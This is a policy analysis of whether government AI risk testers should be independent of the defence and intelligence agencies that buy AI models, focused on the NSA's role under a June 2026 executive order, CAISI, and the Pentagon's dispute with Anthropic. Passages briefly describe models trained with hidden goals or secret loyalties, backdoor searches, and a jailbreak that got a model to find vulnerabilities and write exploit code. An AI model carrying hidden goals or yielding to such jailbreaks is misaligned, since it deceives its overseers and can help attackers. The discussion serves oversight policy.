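# Keeping government AI testers independent of the military agencies that buy AI models

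## Testing AI models and buying them: why governments might keep the two apart

Governments test advanced AI models to find out what harm they could do, and they also buy them, including for their armed forces and intelligence services. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency inside the Department of Defense, now does both. It uses advanced models in its own work, and under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, its director decides which models have hacking abilities so strong that the government should ask to see them before release. Other testing bodies are in civilian ministries, including CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute.

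Here, a tester is a government body that assesses what an AI model can do and what harm it could cause. A buyer is a defence or intelligence agency that acquires models for its own use. The question is whether testers should be independent of buyers, and what testers would lose if they were, since much of their access and expertise comes from the security agencies.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Because that standard keeps rising, lawmakers have looked for a numerical threshold to identify them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that an earlier federal rule and a California bill set it at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, while the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. This measure is attractive because developers can know it before training starts. But they can also stay just below the threshold, or add dangerous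 abilities afterwards with further training that takes little compute. Someone still has to examine the models that the threshold picks out.

### Two kinds of test

Risk testers try to find out what harm a model could do or enable, whoever uses it. They might check whether it can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. In acceptance testing, a buyer, or someone working for the buyer, checks whether a product does the job it is bought for. The same test can serve both purposes. A set of hacking tasks, for example, measures both a danger to hospitals and a model's value to a military cyber unit. But the results inform different decisions. A buyer uses them to decide whether to purchase the model and how to use it, while a risk tester's findings bear on who else should have it, when, and with what safeguards.

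MYSTIC DEPOT, a call to industry in early 2026, is a good example of acceptance testing. It came from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. They wanted an "evaluation harness", meaning software and methods for running any company's model through the same tasks and scoring the results. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’*, the harness had to work on ordinary networks, in classified clouds and on machines with no outside connection. It also had to simulate failing communications and launch automated attacks on the model under test. The agencies wanted to know whether people working with AI achieve better results than either alone, the defence journalist Michael Peck reported, and they ruled out built-in advantages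 for particular vendors. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* adds that the tasks had to be hard to game and that open models were to supply the baseline for scores.

None of this is improper, and a military that fielded AI without such tests would be negligent. The tests are also hard to do well. The Pentagon's test office warned its own teams in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) that model outputs are unpredictable and shift with small changes in input, so one test result is a poor guide to the next situation. But the reported requirements of MYSTIC DEPOT all concern the government's own use. Even the simulated attacks test whether an enemy could confuse or hijack a model the U.S. government is using. A buyer can run an excellent acceptance test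 without examining what a criminal could do with the same model after its public release.

### How a buyer's interest can bend a risk test

In an invented case, a company finishes a model called Larch and plans to sell it to the public. The defence ministry wants it badly, because in trials Larch finds weaknesses in foreign military networks within hours. Larch can also find weaknesses in the control systems of water utilities, and after release any subscriber could use it to do so. The government's tester is part of the defence ministry, and its head reports to the official in charge of buying Larch, so the test could go wrong even if nobody lies.

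Problems can start with the choice of what to test. If the tester has only enough staff for a few weeks' work and the official asks for the military networks first, the water utilities may never be tested. Auditors also face this problem. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US agencies for Congress, sets the rules for public auditors in its *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024). The threats to an auditor's independence listed there include outside interference with the scope of the work or the choice of procedures, and restrictions on money and time.

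Suppose the tester does try the utilities, and Larch breaks into four simulated plants out of ten. Whether four is too many depends on a threshold that no measurement can settle, and an official who has already seen the score can set it at five. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) recall that the engineer Chauncey Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power equal to the risks people accept in routine living, about 100 deaths a year per million people. He held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that talk of an AI arms race is now lowering the thresholds for military AI. They mainly criticise the AI industry and the safety organisations around it, and they reason from the history of safety engineering rather than from a measured sample of tests, but the pressure they describe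 would apply equally to a defence ministry in a hurry.

The danger grows when one official both sets the standard and applies it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu makes this objection to the NSA director's role, arguing that no outside party with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch an error.

Someone with the power to overrule the testers could also soften a report's wording. They might change "Larch enables attacks on water supplies" to "Larch performs comparably to some existing tools", and both sentences may be true. For this reason, GAO counts the power to overrule auditors on a report's content as a separate threat to their independence.

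Keeping test details secret is legitimate when a full account would tell attackers how to proceed, but secrecy can just as easily hide an embarrassing result. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complaining that, under the June order, the NSA labels models using a classified benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest. The same month, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the government about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The White House completed its testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

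Findings on Larch that arrive after its release come too late to prevent anything, but a long review before release leaves the ministry with the model while the public goes without it. The June order allows the government up to thirty days with a model, but De Mooy points out that nobody has defined when that period starts, what justifies an extension, or what happens when it ends.

Finally, the buyer may favour one supplier or be in conflict with another. The Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The dispute was about terms of use rather than test results, but a tester inside the same department would have to assess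 fairly the products of a company that its superiors were fighting in court.

A buyer does not always want a lenient test. The ministry may want Larch on sale so that commercial income pays for the next version, or it may want to be the only user, in which case an alarming report and a long hold suit it better. An outsider who does not know which motive the ministry has cannot correct for the bias by reading the report more sceptically.

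The example has some basis in fact. In April 2026 Anthropic was holding back a model, Mythos Preview, because of its hacking capabilities. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute had access to it, while the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to defend civilian networks, did not. Defense One, citing the New York Times, wrote that by August the NSA was using a version of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA's deputy director said that month that the agency wanted access to "all the models". In September Defense One (2026) reported that the agency was giving its staff AI tools while helping to carry out the June order, which includes classified tests.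 None of these reports alleges that the NSA has shaded a finding, but they show that it both uses the models and helps to test them, which gives it a motive and an opportunity to do so.

### The case for testing by the buyers

A serious argument against separation is that security agencies have knowledge and resources that testers need. To judge whether a model's hacking skills are new and dangerous, a tester has to know what skilled attackers can already do, and much of that knowledge is classified. Security agencies also have cleared staff and facilities for safely trying out working attacks. A civilian body that starts with none of these has to borrow them or rely on the developers. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* warns that enforcement means little if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the companies under audit.

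Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, went further on access. In May 2026 he said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to see such models early (Defense One, *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). The spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed at the time about who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

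Buyers also have reason to want accurate test results, because they will run the model on their own networks and depend on it in operations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that regular benchmarking lets the Pentagon screen out weak systems and discover risky behaviour before deployment.

The argument from knowledge shows that security agencies should take part in testing, and perhaps that they should see models first, but not that they should control the verdict. Himes himself wanted the Commerce Department to have a role. The argument from self-interest is strong for failures that would hurt the buyer, but much weaker for Larch, which works well for the ministry and is dangerous to a water company's customers.

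### Six questions and four remedies

Whether a tester can resist this kind of pressure depends on particulars that an organisation chart rarely shows. Six questions bring them out, and each of the institutions examined later faces the same six:

1. Who appoints and removes the head?
2. Who controls the money and the staff?
3. Who receives the findings?
4. What access to models and information does the tester have by right?
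5. Who decides on publication?
6. What follows a bad result?

The *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), from INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, sets out a similar list for state auditors. Its eight principles include security of tenure for the head of the audit office, unrestricted access to information, freedom to decide the content and timing of reports and to publish them, effective follow-up, and control over resources. However, auditors examine public bodies that have to give them access to their records, whereas AI testers examine private companies' products, in the United States usually with the company's consent. The fourth question therefore matters more in AI testing than it would in an audit.

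One of the four remedies that recur in the proposals is statutory independence, in which a law protects a body's head, access or reporting so that a minister cannot remove the protection alone. A law modeled on GAO's standards might prohibit abolishing the auditor or interfering with the scope and timing of its work, and require that the legislature be told why a head was removed.

A more modest step is to give testers a separate reporting line. A body's reporting line is the chain of officials it answers to and sends its findings through. GAO considers it a structural threat to independence when auditors are in the same reporting line as the people they audit. A tester could stay in the defence ministry and keep all its clearances, but send its findings directly to the minister or the legislature instead of through the purchasing officials. The Pentagon already has such an official for weapons,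 the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

A duty to publish is meant to counter secrecy and unannounced rewording. Governments have some experience separating what must stay secret from what doesn't have to. De Mooy cites export controls, under which officials published thresholds, such as the bit length of encryption, but kept their assessment methods classified.

The last remedy is to place the tester in a civilian ministry, outside the buyer's chain of command. Nuclear law offers a precedent for this separation, but also a reason for caution about which ministry to choose. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, reprinted by the IFRC (2020), requires states to separate the regulator effectively from any body concerned with the "promotion or utilization" of nuclear energy. A defence ministry uses AI and a commerce ministry commonly promotes it, so by the standard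 of Article 8, moving the tester from one to the other would replace one conflict of interest with another, though perhaps a milder one.

### Independent of whom?

"Independent" can mean independent of the buyer, the developer, or the government of the day, and a testing body may have one kind of independence without the others. CAISI is outside the Department of Defense, and its director, Chris Fall, speaks of "independent, rigorous measurement science". But it tests models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and Fall took the post after his predecessor was reportedly pushed out within four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

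Liu's proposal has a different gap. She would bring in federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are non-profits whose sponsoring government agency restricts their outside work. They do not depend on developers for money, which addresses the problem of company influence. But the Department of Defense would choose the centers, and they already work for it under contract, so they would still depend on the biggest buyer.

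The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* examines the risk that someone secretly trains a model to favour a particular actor. It argues that executive agencies have every reason to look for a bias towards the developer but little reason to look for one towards themselves. Developers depend on the executive for contracts and chip export licences, so they may act on what they think it wants without being ordered to. The foundation therefore wants Congress to put an evaluator in GAO, or in a new body with similar protection from the executive.

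Such an evaluator would be independent of the military buyers and the president, but it would need deep access to the models. The foundation describes an experiment in which researchers hid a goal in a model and asked several teams of auditors to find it. The teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed.

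## Testing led by the National Security Agency: the June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after rejecting an earlier version in May hours before he was due to sign it. Under that version, the government would have asked AI developers to show it their models ninety days before release. Trump said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The final order cut the ninety days to thirty, which his AI adviser David Sacks welcomed because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. The order makes few requests of developers, and most of them go through the NSA.

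### Who builds the benchmark and who decides

Section 3 of the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments sixty days to build a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The departments are the Treasury; Defense, acting through the director of the NSA; and Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy in the White House), the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department through its standards institute, NIST. Section 3 does not name CAISI.

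A model that crosses a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and other Defense Department officials. The Commerce Department, which has the civilian testers, can comment on how the benchmark works but is not on this second list, so it has no assured say when the government applies the benchmark to a model.

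The order does not make entirely clear how much the director decides. The sentence that gives him the power refers to "such a determination", and the only determination mentioned before it is that of the threshold. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien read the order as having the three departments set the threshold together and the director then decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists reads the same text as giving him both tasks. The White House has not made the resulting framework public, so outsiders cannot tell which reading the agencies adopted.

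The same officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model meets the definition, give the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days before its early release to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use, but section 3 doesn't specify them. It also doesn't require the agencies to test the model during the thirty days or limit them to testing. Theo Bearman, one of the experts whom Rosen and O'Brien quote, expects the government to evaluate a model and use it for cyber defence in the same period.

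Section 3 ends with a statement that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for releasing a model. A developer can therefore learn that its model is covered and sell it the next day. Christopher Koopman, who objects to the secret benchmark, also complained that developers can decline the programme but "can't decline the label". This is true, but the NSA has little to measure before a model's release unless the developer provides the model. Once the model is on the market, the agency can label it without the developer's help, but it is then too late for a pre-release review.

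The law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. It also pointed out that secret criteria do not go through the public comment that federal standards usually receive. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the opposite worry, that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. One gap appeared in August, when the White House told developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to Defense One.

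### An agency with orders to use the models

The order assigns the NSA's work to the defense secretary, who acts "through" the agency's director. The director decides whether a model is dangerously good at hacking, and also leads US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks, including hacking. The nominee's written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) list this command among four roles that come with the post.

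The NSA and Cyber Command want to use commercial models themselves. They have formed a joint task force to work out how the models can run safely on the most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks*. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and most of its technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the executive order, made such adoption a general duty. It directs the defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Within 120 days, the agencies had to revise their purchasing rules so that they could quickly bring in new models from several vendors and close the gap between the models available to the public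 and those available to their staff. In the same period, the defence secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security systems.

Those methods are for acceptance testing. The memorandum's aim is AI that is reliable, robust and controllable in the government's hands, which is a sensible aim for a buyer. But it means that within one week the president gave the NSA's director a leading part in judging which models are too dangerous to release without government review, in bringing such models into use, and in writing the tests they must pass before the government uses them. Neither document assigns these jobs to separate staff or sets out what the director should do when they conflict.

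The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, made his remark about wanting "all the models" on 27 August, at a conference in Bethesda, Maryland. He added that "we're going to take advantage of that", and said the agency was interested because of what the models can now do. Defense One noted that "access" could mean several things, such as using a company's online service or running a copy on government machines. Kosiba did not say which models the agency was using or whether any developer had lent it an unreleased one. His remarks show that the NSA is eager to have the models, but not that it has used the pre-release programme to get them.

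### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By then, the department had been in open conflict with one of the main developers for six months. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked it to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not been written for the mass surveillance that AI makes possible.

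On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave them until the 27th to agree. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without restrictions. They refused, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

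The department based its designation on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, and this led to two court cases with opposite results. In California, a federal judge suspended one designation in March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after taking two of the three measures Anthropic was challenging. The memorandum's main argument was that Anthropic would have backdoor access to its models inside national security systems. In court, the government backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining reason was that it did not trust the company, and the judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it.

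In Washington, the federal appeals court refused to suspend the other designation in April, then upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered permitted. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed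 panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The California record documents that the department acted against a supplier first and wrote down most of its security case afterwards. An under secretary, not the NSA, wrote the memorandum setting out that case. It is reasonable to infer that leaders willing to act in that order could also put pressure on a tester below them, which raises the question of whether the department could host a credible tester of Anthropic's models. However, both cases concern contracts and the company's right to criticise the government, and nobody has shown that the NSA altered a test result on an Anthropic model.

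However, some evidence suggests that the NSA has some practical distance from the defense secretary. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April despite the blacklisting, and it later obtained exceptions that let it continue. This also shows how badly the agency wanted the model. Representative Jim Himes said in May that the quarrel had not set the intelligence agencies back in the short term, but he feared a "massive liability" for national security if Hegseth let it drag on out of wounded pride (Defense One, 2026).

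The dispute may harm the tests' credibility more than the tests themselves. If the NSA labelled the next Claude model dangerous, Anthropic's supporters could call it retaliation. If it did not, rivals could attribute that to the agency's use of Mythos. Either suspicion might be unfair, but the agency could not publicly disprove it because the benchmark is classified.

NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to block the government's use of an AI system. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". If a tester depends on such a contract for access, the head of the buying agency can decide whether the testing continues.

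Moving the tester to another department would only partly help. Trump's February instruction applied to every federal agency, so a tester in the Commerce Department would have answered to the same angry president.

### Reports of a stricter regime

In early December, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and described the practice as "like a secret regulatory regime". He also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. According to VandeHei, the administration then asked them to pause that work, but he could not establish whether all of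 them did. He named no source for these claims, and the NSA disputed the reports within days (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

If VandeHei is right, the order's disclaimer of licensing is legally accurate but misleading about what happens in practice. The government had already shown in June that it could block models without a licensing requirement, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two. VandeHei's account also weakens the objection that companies in a dispute with the defense secretary have reason not to confide in an agency under him, since Anthropic apparently did so while suing him.

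The encryption episode involves the NSA's oldest conflict of interest, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. A pause might keep dangerous mathematics away from China, which VandeHei says is what worries intelligence officials. It might also preserve a weakness that the NSA could exploit. The known facts favour the protective explanation, since the agency warned the public sooner than the companies expected and then published guidance on what to do. But the private talks began in the summer and the warning came in December, and outsiders cannot judge whether the delay was necessary.

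### The case for the NSA

VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models, or attack them to find their weaknesses. That skill matters a great deal for a benchmark about hacking, as do the agency's classified knowledge and secure facilities. Test designers also have good reason to keep tasks secret, because a developer who knows the tasks can train a model to pass or fail them.

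The NSA could also work faster than a new civilian body, which would have spent the sixty days the order allowed for the benchmark recruiting staff. Joe O'Brien, in his commentary with Rosen, warns that government hiring and security clearance move more slowly than crises do. Buying models also helps the NSA as a tester, because it can examine those it has acquired for its own use. A civilian tester without a purchasing budget depends more on what developers choose to lend it.

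The argument has limits. The NSA specializes in computer security, but Bearman wants the designation of models to account for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers and for AI that speeds up AI research. He also doubts that government evaluators alone can keep up with the number of new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems gives attackers a new target, although the NSA could probably guard those details better than most agencies.

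Of all these advantages, only speed depends on giving the NSA's director the final word.

### The six questions

| Question | Answer for the NSA under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the head? | The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The order adds no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. |
| Who controls money and staff? | The Department of Defense, within budgets that Congress approves. The order brought no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would have. |
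| Who receives the findings? | Developers and researchers receive assessments "as appropriate". The director consults White House officials, CISA and others in the Defense Department. Section 3 requires no report to Congress. |
| What access is guaranteed? | None before release. Developers may lend a covered model for up to thirty days. |
| Who decides on publication? | The executive branch. The benchmark is classified, and section 3 contains no duty to publish even a summary. |
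| What follows a bad result? | The model gets a label and the government asks for early access. The order gives nobody the power to stop a release. |

The weak powers in the last row limit the harm from the conflict of interest, because a biased label cannot by itself keep a product off the market. They also make the label less useful against a real danger. If the government gained the power to block models, which some believe it already has in practice, the other five answers would matter much more.

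### An outside assessor with a Pentagon sponsor

Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, published in October 2026, would keep the NSA's role and put an assessor between the developers and the agencies. So that one official no longer both sets and applies the standard, Liu proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors. She names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

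Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving the security of cloud services. She accepts that the extra step would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the four centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners, since there is currently no public standard for that choice.

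The proposal handles developers' influence well because the centers do not depend on developers for money. The centers could also catch honest mistakes, such as a badly designed task or a scoring error that makes a mediocre model look very capable. Liu worries mainly about errors of this kind, and the Pentagon has no obvious reason to resent having them corrected.

It deals much less well with the buyer's influence, because the Department of Defense would choose the centers and remain their sponsor. Liu counts the centers' "existing working relationships with the very agencies" that build the benchmark as a qualification. Those relationships help with speed and clearances, but they also give a center reason to think about its next contract before contradicting its sponsor. The risk is plausible, since IDA lost contract work in 2025 when the Pentagon cut its weapons-testing office.

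This would matter in a dispute like the one with Anthropic. Suppose a center found a new Claude model harmless while the defense secretary was telling a court that the company was a threat. The center's report would go to agencies including one under the secretary's command, and the officials making the final decision could disregard it. With the findings classified, the public might never learn of the disagreement. The center would have improved the evidence, but it would not have changed who appoints the director, who may publish, or what happens after a bad result.

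Three changes would strengthen the plan. A department other than Defense could choose and pay the center, the center could send its report to the congressional intelligence committees and the NSA at the same time, and the director could be required to explain in writing any departure from the report. The Energy Department is an obvious candidate for sponsor because its national laboratories already do classified work. But NSPM-11 also directs the department to develop ways of applying AI to national security missions, so it too has an interest in the models.

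## The civilian testing centre in the US Commerce Department

The United States already has an AI risk tester, CAISI, outside the chain of command of the military and intelligence agencies that buy AI models. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Events in 2026 suggest that a civilian home is not enough to make a tester independent. CAISI lost two directors in about three months, and in June the administration made its most drastic decision about an AI model, apparently with little use of CAISI's tests.

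### One centre, three names

The centre started as the US AI Safety Institute, which Axios traces to a 2023 Biden administration executive order. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as NIST (2025) confirmed. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI.

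NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's current duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that may threaten national security, such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. It compares American models with foreign ones and looks for backdoors in the foreign ones. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and work for American dominance of international standards.

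CAISI, a small office, both examines the industry's products and defends the industry's interests. This is a poor arrangement by the standard of the nuclear convention, which separates regulators from promoters, even though the military is not involved. The dual role is a particular problem when CAISI assesses Chinese models, as it did with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Its measurements may be sound, but a body with orders to secure American dominance will have trouble convincing sceptics in other countries.

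No law sets out these duties, according to Transformer's July 2026 analysis *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Lutnick or his successor could therefore change the centre's purpose on their own authority.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI has access to unreleased models only because developers allow it. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements in 2024 and have since updated the terms. NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then CAISI had completed more than forty evaluations, some on unreleased models.

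Developers often lend the centre versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. The public version of a model usually refuses to help with an attack, so a tester who questions it may learn only how well the refusals work. With the refusals removed, the tester can measure what the model can do, which matters if a user gets round the safeguards or a thief copies the model. The safeguards need a separate test, in which the tester tries to get past them.

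The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where testers can use tasks that would be dangerous to reveal, even though the centre's duty is to lead unclassified evaluations. NIST does not explain in either document how the work is divided. Perhaps CAISI supplies the contact with the developers while a security agency leads the classified tests. If so, a buyer may be in charge of the tests whose results outsiders cannot check.

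The arrangement depends on the goodwill of companies. After its dispute with the government in June, Anthropic promised government testers staff to work alongside them, computing power for their tests, and expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). CAISI is small and could certainly use the help, but it would then be testing Anthropic's models with resources that Anthropic could withdraw.

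### How the buyers take part

Defence and intelligence agencies work with the centre through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the centre set up in November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA; the Energy Department and ten national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. They lend experts and equipment, develop test methods together, and carry out joint risk assessments and simulated attacks on models.

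TRAINS is a good answer to the complaint that a civilian tester would lack the security agencies' knowledge, and a civilian body still chairs the taskforce. But it also gives buyers an early look at what the models can do. Its subjects include "conventional military capabilities", which must interest a weapons buyer at least as much as a risk tester. NIST's two announcements don't limit how the military members may use what they learn.

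CAISI also does some work directly for purchasers. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing office, which runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI helps develop methods for measuring how well models perform in everyday government work and how secure they are, and helps write guidelines for assessing a model before an agency uses it. GSA says the goal is to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely.

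This work supports acceptance testing, so CAISI is not entirely separate from procurement. However, the agreement gives CAISI no say in which model an agency buys, and GSA is not a defence or intelligence agency. The conflict of interest is much weaker than at the NSA, whose staff may depend on a model they have tested.

### A director for four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, but he lasted only four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided on a different course. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that Burns had to leave after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also writes that the White House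 stepped in, and attributes the decision partly to its dislike of Anthropic.

The administration was evidently divided over Anthropic. On 17 April, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Axios reported that both sides called the meeting productive. A director's past job at a company under test is a reason to keep him away from that company's models, but the department could have done that without removing him.

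Lutnick replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the centre with him, according to a senior Commerce official whose account became public only in October. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

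### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that the government had known the release date and had not objected.

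Two days later, Amazon's chief executive phoned Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get round its safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the events of Friday 12 June. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At one o'clock, by the company's account, the government gave it ninety minutes to take both versions down. At about half past five, Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

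The company and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. The administration objected to Anthropic's attitude as much as to the technology. An official told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and had released the model anyway. The government had also threatened export controls some weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos.

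CAISI was close to these events but seems to have had little effect on them. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the model and that his office appears to have tested it days before the withdrawal, but that the evaluations had little influence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) lists Lutnick, who signed the letter, and Bessent, who had no direct responsibility for AI testing, among the people in charge. Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit.

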